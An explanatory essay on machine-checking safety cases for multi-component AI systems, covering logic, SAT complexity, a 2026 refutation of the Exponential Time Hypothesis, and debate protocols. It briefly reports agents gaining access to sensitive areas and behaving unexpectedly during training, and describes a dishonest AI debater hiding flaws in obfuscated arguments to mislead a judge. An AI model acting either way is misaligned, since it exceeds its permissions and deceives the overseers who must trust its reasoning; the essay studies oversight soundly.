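# Machine-checked safety arguments for AI systems built from many components

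## Safety cases and what a machine can check in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Developers usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release an AI model. Someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments of the same form about security, reliability or any other important property.

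*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states the property the system should have. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. In a case of any size, the argument has layers, with evidence supporting low-level claims that in turn support higher ones, up to the top claim. Certification by standard usually leaves the argument out. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs but no explicit account of why a program that meets them is safe.

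*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. ("Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models.) In its example for a language model, the objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope covers who can use the model, here anyone with a free account, and how far the model may improve through better prompts, added software and further training before the developer has to write a new case. The model is considered unsafe until the argument shows that it is safe.

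### From reactors to language models

The practice developed in heavy industry, largely in Britain and after accidents. British nuclear engineers wrote safety cases for reactor designs from the 1950s, following the 1957 Windscale accident, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. British officials were still drafting rules in response when a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large amount of dioxin, and the European Community then required hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". Offshore oil kept its older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry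 recommended safety cases, and within a decade reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%.

That fall is a before-and-after figure for one industry, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes after the disaster. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Critics have objected that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the document may create a false sense of assurance.

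Early safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. So they demanded an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. For years these arguments were still written in prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, quoted by Rushby, reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases just to extract the argument. Diagram notations followed, chiefly Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Argument-Evidence, in which boxes and arrows show what supports each claim. The diagrams made arguments easier to read, but Rushby complains that parts of both notations have no defined meaning, or only the meaning that a particular software tool gives them.

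*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for AI, lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that now use safety cases. Under the definition it uses, a case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but only "valid" has an exact meaning in logic.

Governments and AI companies began to take up the idea in about 2024. The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced research on it in August 2024. Models at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing this were enough to argue that the models would not cause those harms. AISI wanted to sketch the arguments that more capable models would need. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, published that November, gives a pattern for arguing that a model has no offensive hacking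 ability.

Developers already had safety frameworks, company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. A safety case concerns a single system. Buhl and colleagues want it both to confirm that the developer followed its own framework and to justify that framework by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough. They also value the method's flexibility, because fixed rules for a fast-moving technology soon become wrong, whereas a safety case lets developers choose whatever tests suit a new system, provided they explain the choice.

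By 2026 the proposals had moved from release to training. On September 28 OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Under its guidelines several senior managers review the argument and each can veto the run, according to a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The site also reports that earlier the same day OpenAI had said it was pausing training of its newest model after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. In November the British House of Commons Business,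 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of safety evidence before release.

A manager with a veto has to read the safety case first. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, points out that the case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages of documents, diagrams, analyses and tests. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) imagined altering a good safety case slightly, so that it no longer held together. He was not confident that a human reviewer would notice, and suggested having a machine check whether a case holds together.

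### An office assistant

A small example is enough for the experiment. A company gives its staff an office assistant with four parts: a language model, a mail tool, a web tool, and a permission gate that inspects outgoing messages. The top claim, S, is that no customer record leaves the company. The argument assumes four premises.

- G: the gate refuses any message that holds a customer record.
- M: all mail passes through the gate.
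- W: the web tool cannot upload anything.
- C: mail and the web are the only ways out.

Three rules connect the premises to the top claim. G and M together give SM, the statement that no record leaves by mail. W gives SW, that no record leaves by the web. SM, SW and C together give S. The derivation takes three steps:

1. G and M hold, so SM holds.
2. W holds, so SW holds.
3. SM, SW and C hold, so S holds.

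The argument is compositional, meaning it derives the safety of the whole assistant from claims about its parts and how they connect. None of the premises are about the language model. The argument relies on the gate and the two tools to keep records inside, regardless of what text the model produces. This helps because it is much easier to make definite claims about a gate than about a language model.

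Now delete C. To a tired reader the remaining argument still looks reasonable, since mail is safe and the web is safe. A program that looks for a way to make every remaining premise and rule true while S is false finds this one:

| Statement | G | M | W | SM | SW | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | true | true | true | true | true | false | false |

G, M and W are true. The first two rules hold because their results, SM and SW, are true. The third rule also holds, because it applies only when SM, SW and C are all true, and C is false. In the office, the gate, the mail routing and the web tool all work as described, and a record leaves by some other route, perhaps a calendar invitation or a shared folder.

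The program finds the gap without using what the letters stand for, so it would find the same gap if they stood for claims about valves in a chemical plant instead of mail and records. For the same reason, it cannot determine whether C is true. Someone has to check that by going through the assistant's connections.

### Whether it follows and whether it is true

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The office argument is valid with C but not without it. Whether the version with C is also sound depends on whether its premises are true of the office.

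Rushby uses Socrates to illustrate the difference between an invalid inference and a false premise. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" do not imply that Socrates is dead, so a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, will reject the step. If the first premise is "all men are blue-eyed" and the conclusion is that Socrates has blue eyes, the prover accepts the argument, because the conclusion follows from the premises even though the first is false. People are unreliable at checking inferences, which machines do well. Many university students accept the inference from "all roses are flowers" and "some flowers fade quickly" to "some roses fade quickly", although the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips.

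The rules of a safety argument need the same scrutiny as its facts, because a rule such as "G and M give SM" is logically just another premise. Suppose someone sends half a customer record in each of two messages, and neither half counts as a record by itself. The gate does what G states and all mail passes through it, but a record still leaves by mail. The rule is therefore false for this office, but checking the argument's validity will not reveal that. A reviewer who thinks of this trick can add to the rule a premise that nobody can spread a record over several messages, and the machine will then track where the argument uses that premise.

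Contradictory premises need a separate check, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from them. Suppose a log shows that one message bypassed the gate, and an author adds "some mail does not pass the gate" to the case without removing M. S would still follow, but so would its opposite, and a tool that tested only whether S follows would report success. Programs can also test whether the premises can all be true together, whether the argument is circular, and whether every part of it connects to the top claim.

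Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Logic doubt is doubt about the reasoning, given what we know. Epistemic doubt is doubt about what we know: the system, its surroundings and the ways it can fail. Rushby argues that mechanical checking can largely eliminate logic doubt and that reducing epistemic doubt is harder. A premise in a formal proof may rest on little more than an expert's word, and reviewers then have to judge the expert's reasons. Rushby once checked a version of the ontological argument with a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs and the computer checks every step. The result was a formally correct proof that God exists, but Rushby expects most readers to want to examine its premises closely.

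Knowledge doubt is easier to settle for W than for C. An engineer can test W by trying to upload a file, but C states that a list of routes is complete, and testing the listed routes cannot reveal a missing one. Rushby suspected that showing such completeness, for instance that engineers have identified every hazard, would be much harder than showing that the recorded knowledge is correct. One approach is to search for defeaters, which are stated doubts that, if true, remove the support for a premise or a step. "The calendar tool sends invitations to outside addresses" is a defeater for C. The search has no natural end. Rushby (2020) accepts in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that full knowledge would require omniscience, and proposes instead that people should be very sure they have attended to all doubts and objections.

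People disagree about whether a safety argument should be strictly valid. The developers of the first structured cases thought it could not be, because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. They treated the argument as inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Some of them drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who gave the example that scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, Peterson is a Swede, and so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. There is no generally accepted way to measure how good such an argument is, so there is no settled standard for a machine to apply.

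Rushby answers by confining the uncertainty to the bottom-level claims. Reviewers weigh the evidence for each of these claims and treat the claim as settled once the evidence passes some threshold. Every step above that level must follow strictly. In the office example, all the doubt about whether the gate catches every record is then in G rather than in the three steps. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it will work in practice.

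It makes the reasoning checkable, but it treats likely claims as settled, and the resulting error grows with the size of the case. If each of the four premises is 95% likely and the rules are certain, the chance that at least one premise fails can be as high as 4 × 5%, so the argument shows only that S is at least 80% likely. With 300 independent premises at 99% each, the chance that they all hold is about 5%. A long argument can pass every logical check and still support its conclusion only weakly, unless the evidence for each premise is very strong.

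### How much work the checking takes

Proof checking means confirming that each step of a given proof follows the rules. The proof for the office assistant has three steps. A program checks them in order, confirming that each step matches a rule and uses only premises or the results of earlier steps. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Proof search means looking for a proof when nobody has supplied one, and it can be far harder.

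The crudest method is a truth table. It has one row for every way of assigning true or false to the statements, and the program looks for a row in which all the premises and rules are true and the conclusion is false. The office argument has seven statements (G, M, W, C, SM, SW and S), which gives 2^7 = 128 rows. An argument with 300 statements gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. At 10^18 rows a second, checking the whole table would take about 2 × 10^72 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

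Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input under the best possible method. The class P contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the number of steps is the cube of the input size, an input of size 300 takes 27 million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

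NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can verify in polynomial time, even if the certificate is hard to find. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The certificate is that assignment. SAT is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. Nobody knows of a polynomial-time method for SAT, and finding one would yield a polynomial-time method for every other problem in the class.

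Validity has short certificates for "no" instead of "yes". Once someone has found a row of values that refutes the argument, like the one for the argument without C, it can be checked quickly. A "yes" means that no such row exists. Problems with short certificates for "no" make up the class coNP. Deciding validity for arguments built from "and", "or" and "not" is coNP-complete, and again no polynomial-time method is known. A SAT solver can handle both problems. To test validity, the user adds "S is false" to the premises and asks the solver for an assignment that makes them all true. Any such assignment is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that there is none, the argument is valid.

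PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of NP and coNP. A typical PSPACE-complete problem is deciding whether a system of many interacting parts can ever reach a forbidden state. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but a program can explore them while holding only a few in memory at once, though this may take a very long time. Undecidable problems are outside all of these classes, because no program gives the right answer on every input. One example is deciding whether a statement is valid in first-order logic, the logic of phrases such as "every message" and "some customer".

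These classifications all concern the worst inputs of each size, and a particular safety argument may be much easier. Rushby notes that engineers routinely run SAT solvers, and SMT solvers, which extend them to numbers and other data, on problems with millions of terms. In 2010, he described the arguments in safety cases as "large, but simple". The later report goes further and predicts that nearly all of their reasoning steps will fit a restricted pattern called the Horn rule, "if all of these hold, then this holds", with a single conclusion and no "or". The three rules of the office assistant have that form.

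## Theorems on checking a whole argument

The office assistant's argument is easy for a machine to check because none of its rules contains an "or". Other safety arguments will need one. An engineer may know that each of thirty connectors is either switched off or filtered, without knowing which, and the argument then has to work for every combination. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about how well any program can do if it must handle every possible argument.

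### Turning validity into SAT

The premises imply the claim exactly when they cannot all be true together with its denial, which is why a SAT solver can test validity. Solvers take their input as clauses. A clause joins statements, or denials of statements, with "or", and the solver has to make every clause true at once. The rule "if G and M hold, then SM holds" becomes "not G, or not M, or SM", because the only way to break the rule is to have G and M true and SM false. With the top claim S denied, the office argument becomes eight clauses:

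1. G
2. M
3. W
4. C
5. not G, or not M, or SM
6. not W, or SW
7. not SM, or not SW, or not C, or S
8. not S

Clauses 1 to 4 are the premises about the gate, the mail, the web tool and the list of exits. Clauses 1 and 2 make G and M true, so clause 5 can hold only if SM is true. Clauses 3 and 6 likewise require SW to be true. Clause 7 then requires S, which clause 8 forbids. No assignment satisfies all eight clauses, so the argument is valid. If the author deletes clause 4, the solver finds the same counterexample as before, with C false.

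The translation also works in reverse. Any logical formula can serve as the only premise of an argument whose conclusion is a contradiction, such as "the gate is on and the gate is not on". The argument is valid exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A program that could quickly check every argument could therefore quickly solve SAT.

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He started from an arbitrary problem in NP and the program that verifies its certificates. The program runs for polynomially many steps and uses polynomially many memory cells, so its whole run fits into a polynomial-size table with one row per step. Cook used one variable for each possible content of each table entry. His clauses state that the first row holds the input and some unknown certificate,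 that each row follows from the one above it, and that the program accepts at the end. The resulting formula is only polynomially larger than the input, and it is satisfiable exactly when the program accepts some certificate for that input. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, the same construction shows that checking validity is coNP-complete.

A polynomial-time checker for arbitrary safety arguments would also solve the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. The checker would also solve the tens of thousands of other problems that are equivalent to this one.

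With two possibilities each, the thirty connectors have 2^30 combinations, about a billion. If no connector affects another, a program can examine each one separately and needs only sixty small checks. The difficulty comes from choices that interact, for instance when two filters share a licence and cannot both run. Cook's theorem implies that some interactions of this kind make checking as hard as any problem in coNP, but it does not establish how often they occur in safety cases.

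### Checking a proof and finding one

Resolution is a proof method with a single rule. The rule takes one clause that contains a statement and another that contains its denial, removes the statement and its denial, and joins what is left of the two clauses. The refutation here takes seven steps. Clauses 5 and 1 give "not M, or SM", and combining that with clause 2 gives SM. Clauses 6 and 3 give SW. Three more steps reduce clause 7 to S. The last step combines S with "not S" to give an empty clause, which nothing can make true.

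A program checks a resolution proof by looking up two earlier clauses at each step and confirming that they resolve to the new clause. The work therefore depends on the proof's length, not on the effort that went into finding it. A regulator could leave the search to the developer, require the full proof, and run only a small checker.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel imagined a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, which would let mathematicians leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts the letter. Gödel's problem is in NP because a proof of length n is a certificate that a program can check quickly. So if P equals NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem with a formal proof that is not too long, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step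 Towards Optiland* (2026).

### Valid arguments without short proofs

That proviso matters because some valid arguments have only extremely long proofs, at least in some proof systems. Suppose a safety case states that each of eleven AI agents runs on one of ten isolated machines and that no two agents share a machine. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. Writing the description as clauses takes 110 statements, one for each pairing of an agent with a machine. There are 561 clauses, of which 11 each require one agent to run on some machine and 550 each forbid one pair of agents from sharing a particular machine. This is an instance of the pigeonhole principle, the general fact that n + 1 objects cannot fit into n places with at most one object in each.

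Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long in n. He considered the assignments that come closest to satisfying every clause, in which n of the objects each have their own place and one is left over. He matched each of these assignments with a long clause in the proof, and showed that each long clause can match only a tiny fraction of them. The proof must therefore contain exponentially many long clauses.

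This limits real SAT solvers, because the search inside most of them amounts to building a resolution proof. Without extra techniques, such a solver needs exponential time on the agents and machines example. Many other formulas are also hard for resolution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that almost all random formulas with three statements per clause and enough clauses are contradictory, but that their shortest resolution refutations are exponentially long in the number of statements.

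Other proof systems do better on Haken's example. Cook had shown in 1976 that the pigeonhole principle has proofs of polynomial length if a proof may introduce names for new combinations of statements. In 1979, Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that some proof system gives every valid propositional argument a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP and coNP are the same class. They counted as a proof system any format whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. If such a system existed, its proofs would be short certificates of validity, so validity would belong to NP. Because validity is coNP-complete, NP and coNP would then be the same class. Conversely, if the two classes are the same, validity has short certificates, and these form a proof system of the required kind.

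Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they are right, the shortest proofs of some valid arguments will grow faster than any polynomial, no matter which format a regulator prescribes. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

### Arguments about every message

So far a single letter has stood for premise G, which applies to every message. To reason about G's content, for instance to use the fact that a message with a record attached also "holds" that record, a checker needs first-order logic, which has "every" and "some". In that logic, G becomes "for every message x, if x holds a customer record, then the gate refuses x".

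When the objects form a known finite list, "every" makes the argument longer but no harder in kind. A rule about any three of 50 agents expands into 50³ = 125,000 rules without "every", which a SAT solver can check. An argument about messages can't be expanded this way, because nobody knows how many messages the staff will send.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid. Turing's proof, in today's terms, starts from his result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He showed how to describe any program in first-order premises from which "this program stops" follows exactly when the program does stop. A program that could decide whether any first-order argument is valid could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

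A program can still confirm that a valid first-order argument is valid, because Gödel proved in 1929 that every such argument has a proof. The program generates all proofs in order of length until it reaches a proof of the argument. If the argument is invalid, the search runs forever. An engineer who stops the program after a week without a result cannot tell whether the argument is invalid or the proof would have appeared the next day. No program can compute in advance how long to wait for any given argument, because such a limit would make it possible to decide whether any first-order argument is valid, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

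Running a second search for counterexamples at the same time helps, but it can miss some invalid arguments. For example, suppose an argument has two premises: every log entry has a later one, and if entry B is later than A and C is later than B, then C is later than A. The argument concludes that some entry is later than itself. This is true in any finite log that satisfies the premises, because someone who keeps moving to a later entry must eventually return to one already visited. It can be false in a log that never ends, so the argument is invalid, but a program that tries larger and larger finite logs will never find the counterexample.

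### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The search always ends for propositional arguments, but it can take very long. Researchers have long known methods that need fewer steps than the 2^n of a full truth table for n statements. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three statements in each clause. (This Cook is a mathematics consultant, not the Cook of the 1971 theorem.) The algorithm takes roughly 1.618^n steps. For 300 statements that is about 5 × 10^62 steps instead of 2 × 10^90, which is far fewer but still far too many to carry out.

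In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how fast algorithms for 3-SAT can become. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c > 0, every such algorithm needs at least 2^(c·n) steps on its worst inputs with n variables. A strong version, SETH, adds that as the permitted clause length grows, no algorithm stays much faster than trying all 2^n assignments.

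On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. One of its models had found an algorithm that disproves it. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time for clauses of any fixed maximum length as 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every fixed c > 0. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. When the clauses encode a safety argument with its claim negated, a count of zero means that the argument is valid.

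Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published the next day, reaches the same conclusion with an algorithm that also counts solutions. An internal Claude model had found the core of this algorithm on October 16, producing 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, although OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper.

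The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The table takes the unstated constant as 1 and uses logarithms to base 2:

| Number of statements, n | Exponent as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1 |
| 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) | 0.75 |
| 2^256 (about 10^77) | 0.5 |
| 2^1024 (about 2 × 10^308) | 0.31 |

With these figures, the exponent halves only when the number of statements reaches about a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

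The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate the input size at which the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that attains the stated bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does so below 2^(10^10) variables. The 1985 algorithm is therefore faster on any 3-SAT formula that fits into a computer. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that the new method will never beat the technique inside today's SAT solvers, though people have discussed adapting it for practical use.

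### Which hardness claims survive

For 27 years researchers had used the hypothesis to derive other hardness results, and those derivations now start from a false premise. One result was that, if ETH held, no algorithm could find a group of mutual friends, like the one on Facebook, essentially faster than by trying all groups of the given size. Another, derived from SETH, limited how fast a program can find two perpendicular vectors in a long list. Computational Complexity points out that such claims may still be true, though these derivations no longer support them.

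Fortnow had considered this risk in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He described SETH and similar assumptions as strong and uncertain, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. A safety case could reasonably have used one of these results as a premise, for example to argue that no attacker can find a certain weakness within a given time. That argument would have been as valid on October 27, 2026 as on October 25, but nobody could any longer have justified its premise. When people rely on a safety case for years, its hardness assumptions need to be monitored like any other premise.

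The completeness theorems still hold, because Cook's construction translates one problem into another and does not depend on how hard either one is. Haken's bound also holds, since it applies to the number of steps in resolution proofs, whatever other algorithms exist. Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem implies that the new algorithms must work differently from resolution, because they refute sufficiently large random 3-SAT formulas in fewer steps than any resolution proof could.

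The new 3-SAT algorithms give no speedup for many problems in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take about 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a safety argument also adds variables, but the effect is milder. A rule with 20 premises becomes a clause of 21 statements, and splitting it into clauses of three takes 18 new statements, all of which count as variables. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one: for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(n^c) steps. The new algorithms do not come close to refuting this weaker hypothesis.

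The episode also showed that a proof can pass a machine's check while experts in the field cannot follow it. OpenAI had asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside study of the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version they received completely unreadable, and that the group produced a clearer one before release. A machine check is therefore not enough for a safety case, which by definition must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem says what it is meant to say, which Lean cannot do. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's Lean statement and found it correct.

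### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. On December 3, 2026, Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He also told new readers of the blog Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon. If P equals NP, some program can check the validity of every propositional argument in polynomial time. If P does not equal NP, every program will be slow on some arguments, but these may not include any that a safety engineer would write.

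Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The conjecture is about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The determinant, a standard function of a square grid of numbers, needs only polynomially many such operations. The permanent has the same formula without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

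A program can do much more than add and multiply, so VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP or change the work of checking an argument. It is slight evidence that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 97% before the refutation of ETH, 95% after it, and 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

A direct proof faces known obstacles. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists three theorems, from 1975, 1994 and 2008, that each rule out a family of proof techniques for the problem. Maier also describes a public website where AI agents have been working on the problem since November 22, with Lean checking every step. After about twenty hours they had 457 checked lemmas, all small and specific.

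AI systems find proofs of hard theorems without any general fast method. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits that he did not foresee this in 2022, when he still dreamed of a system that would fill in the details of his own proofs. He asks what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means. The worst-case theorems are compatible with these successes, because the theorems people care about may not be among the hardest of their size.

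### Debate as a way to check long arguments

A judge who reads a single proof can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the judge two AI systems that argue against each other. They showed that if both systems play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE.

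A critic claims that the earlier system of ten parts, with ten billion joint states, can reach a forbidden state, and a defender denies it. The shortest route to that state would have fewer than ten billion steps, but that could still be far too many for the judge to read. So the critic names only the joint state halfway along the alleged route, and the defender chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left, which takes at most 34 rounds, and the judge checks that step against the description of the parts.

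If the route exists, the critic can always name a true midpoint and will win. If it does not, then whatever midpoint the critic names, at least one of the two halves is impossible, and a defender who can tell which one will win. The judge never needs to see more than a few dozen of the ten billion states. (A single prover can take a judge equally far if the judge may ask random questions, as Adi Shamir proved in 1990, but his method works on problems in algebraic form, which arguments in English seldom have.)

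The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. The defender has to know which half of the route is impossible, and that may be as hard as the original question. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the resulting problem, obfuscated arguments, in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false claim, with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot say where the argument fails.

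For example, a quick test can show that a 2,048-bit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to find out which half contains the smaller factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a number of this size. A guess has an even chance of being right in each of about a thousand rounds.

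In this example, the judge could also run the quick test. In a dispute over a safety case, the honest side may know from experience that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to turn that experience into a test. The judge could reject all arguments of this form, but would then also reject true claims whose only known supporting arguments are just as long.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and asserts that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw where neither side can find it, the prover cannot identify which estimates are wrong either, so it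 gains no advantage from hiding the flaw. Under certain conditions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

The main condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the claim. Long chains of premises violate this condition. In the earlier example of 300 independent premises, raising the probability of each from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that they all hold from about 5% to about 74%. Errors of less than one percentage point per premise therefore determine whether the claim looks likely or unlikely, and no estimator can be expected to be that exact.

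Redundant safeguards do much better. If a system has three independent safeguards, any one of which is enough, and each fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Raising each failure rate to 11% raises the combined rate to only 1.3 in a thousand. A developer who wants to defend a case in this kind of debate therefore has a reason to build it on redundancy. But the premise "at least one of the three safeguards works" contains an "or", so the argument no longer fits the Horn pattern.

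## Theorems on restricted logics that are fast to check

A premise such as "at least one of the three safeguards works" can make an argument slow to check. If the author avoids such premises, a program can check even a long argument quickly. Other restrictions do not make checking fast, but they guarantee that the program eventually returns yes or no, which no program can do for all of first-order logic. Logicians call a restricted part of a logic a fragment. They have proved how much computation checking takes for the common fragments, so an author can look up what a restriction guarantees before accepting it.

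### Horn rules and the counter algorithm

A Horn rule ("if all of these hold, then this holds") can't have an "or" in its conclusion, but an "or" among its conditions is allowed because the author can write two rules instead. *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* (Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues) gives the example of a steam engine that has to shut down if it overheats or leaks. One rule derives the shutdown from overheating, and another from a leak.

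A program checks an argument made of Horn rules by computing everything the rules derive from the premises, called the closure, and looking for the claim in it. The obvious method is to go through all the rules repeatedly until a pass adds nothing. If 1,000 rules form a chain and the file lists them in reverse order, each pass adds one statement, and the program makes about a million rule checks. In 1984 William Dowling and Jean Gallier published methods that take linear time, meaning time proportional to the length of the argument. *Linear Time Unit Resolution for Propositional Formulas* (Van Gelder, 1995) traces one of them to a 1970s method for analysing formal grammars.

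The method gives each rule a counter, which holds the number of conditions that the program has not yet established. The program also keeps an agenda of established statements that it still has to process. It takes a statement off the agenda and lowers the counter of every rule that has this statement as a condition. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires, and its conclusion goes onto the agenda. For the office assistant, the agenda starts with the four premises G, M, W and C:

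| Statement processed | Counter: G and M give SM | Counter: W gives SW | Counter: SM, SW and C give S | New on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 1 | 3 | G, M, W, C |
| G | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| M | 0 | 1 | 3 | SM |
| W | 0 | 0 | 3 | SW |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| SM | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| SW | 0 | 0 | 0 | S |

No rule has S as a condition, so the run ends there. The program lowered a counter six times, once for each condition in the three rules. It never looks at a condition twice, so it runs in linear time.

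If the author deletes C, the last counter stops at 1 and S never appears. The closure is then G, M, W, SM and SW. Making these five statements true and the other two false gives the same counterexample that a SAT solver finds. This works for every set of Horn rules. Everything in the closure must be true if the premises are. Making only the closure true cannot break a rule, because if all of a rule's conditions are in the closure, the algorithm has added its conclusion too. So if the algorithm fails to derive a claim, the claim does not follow from the premises.

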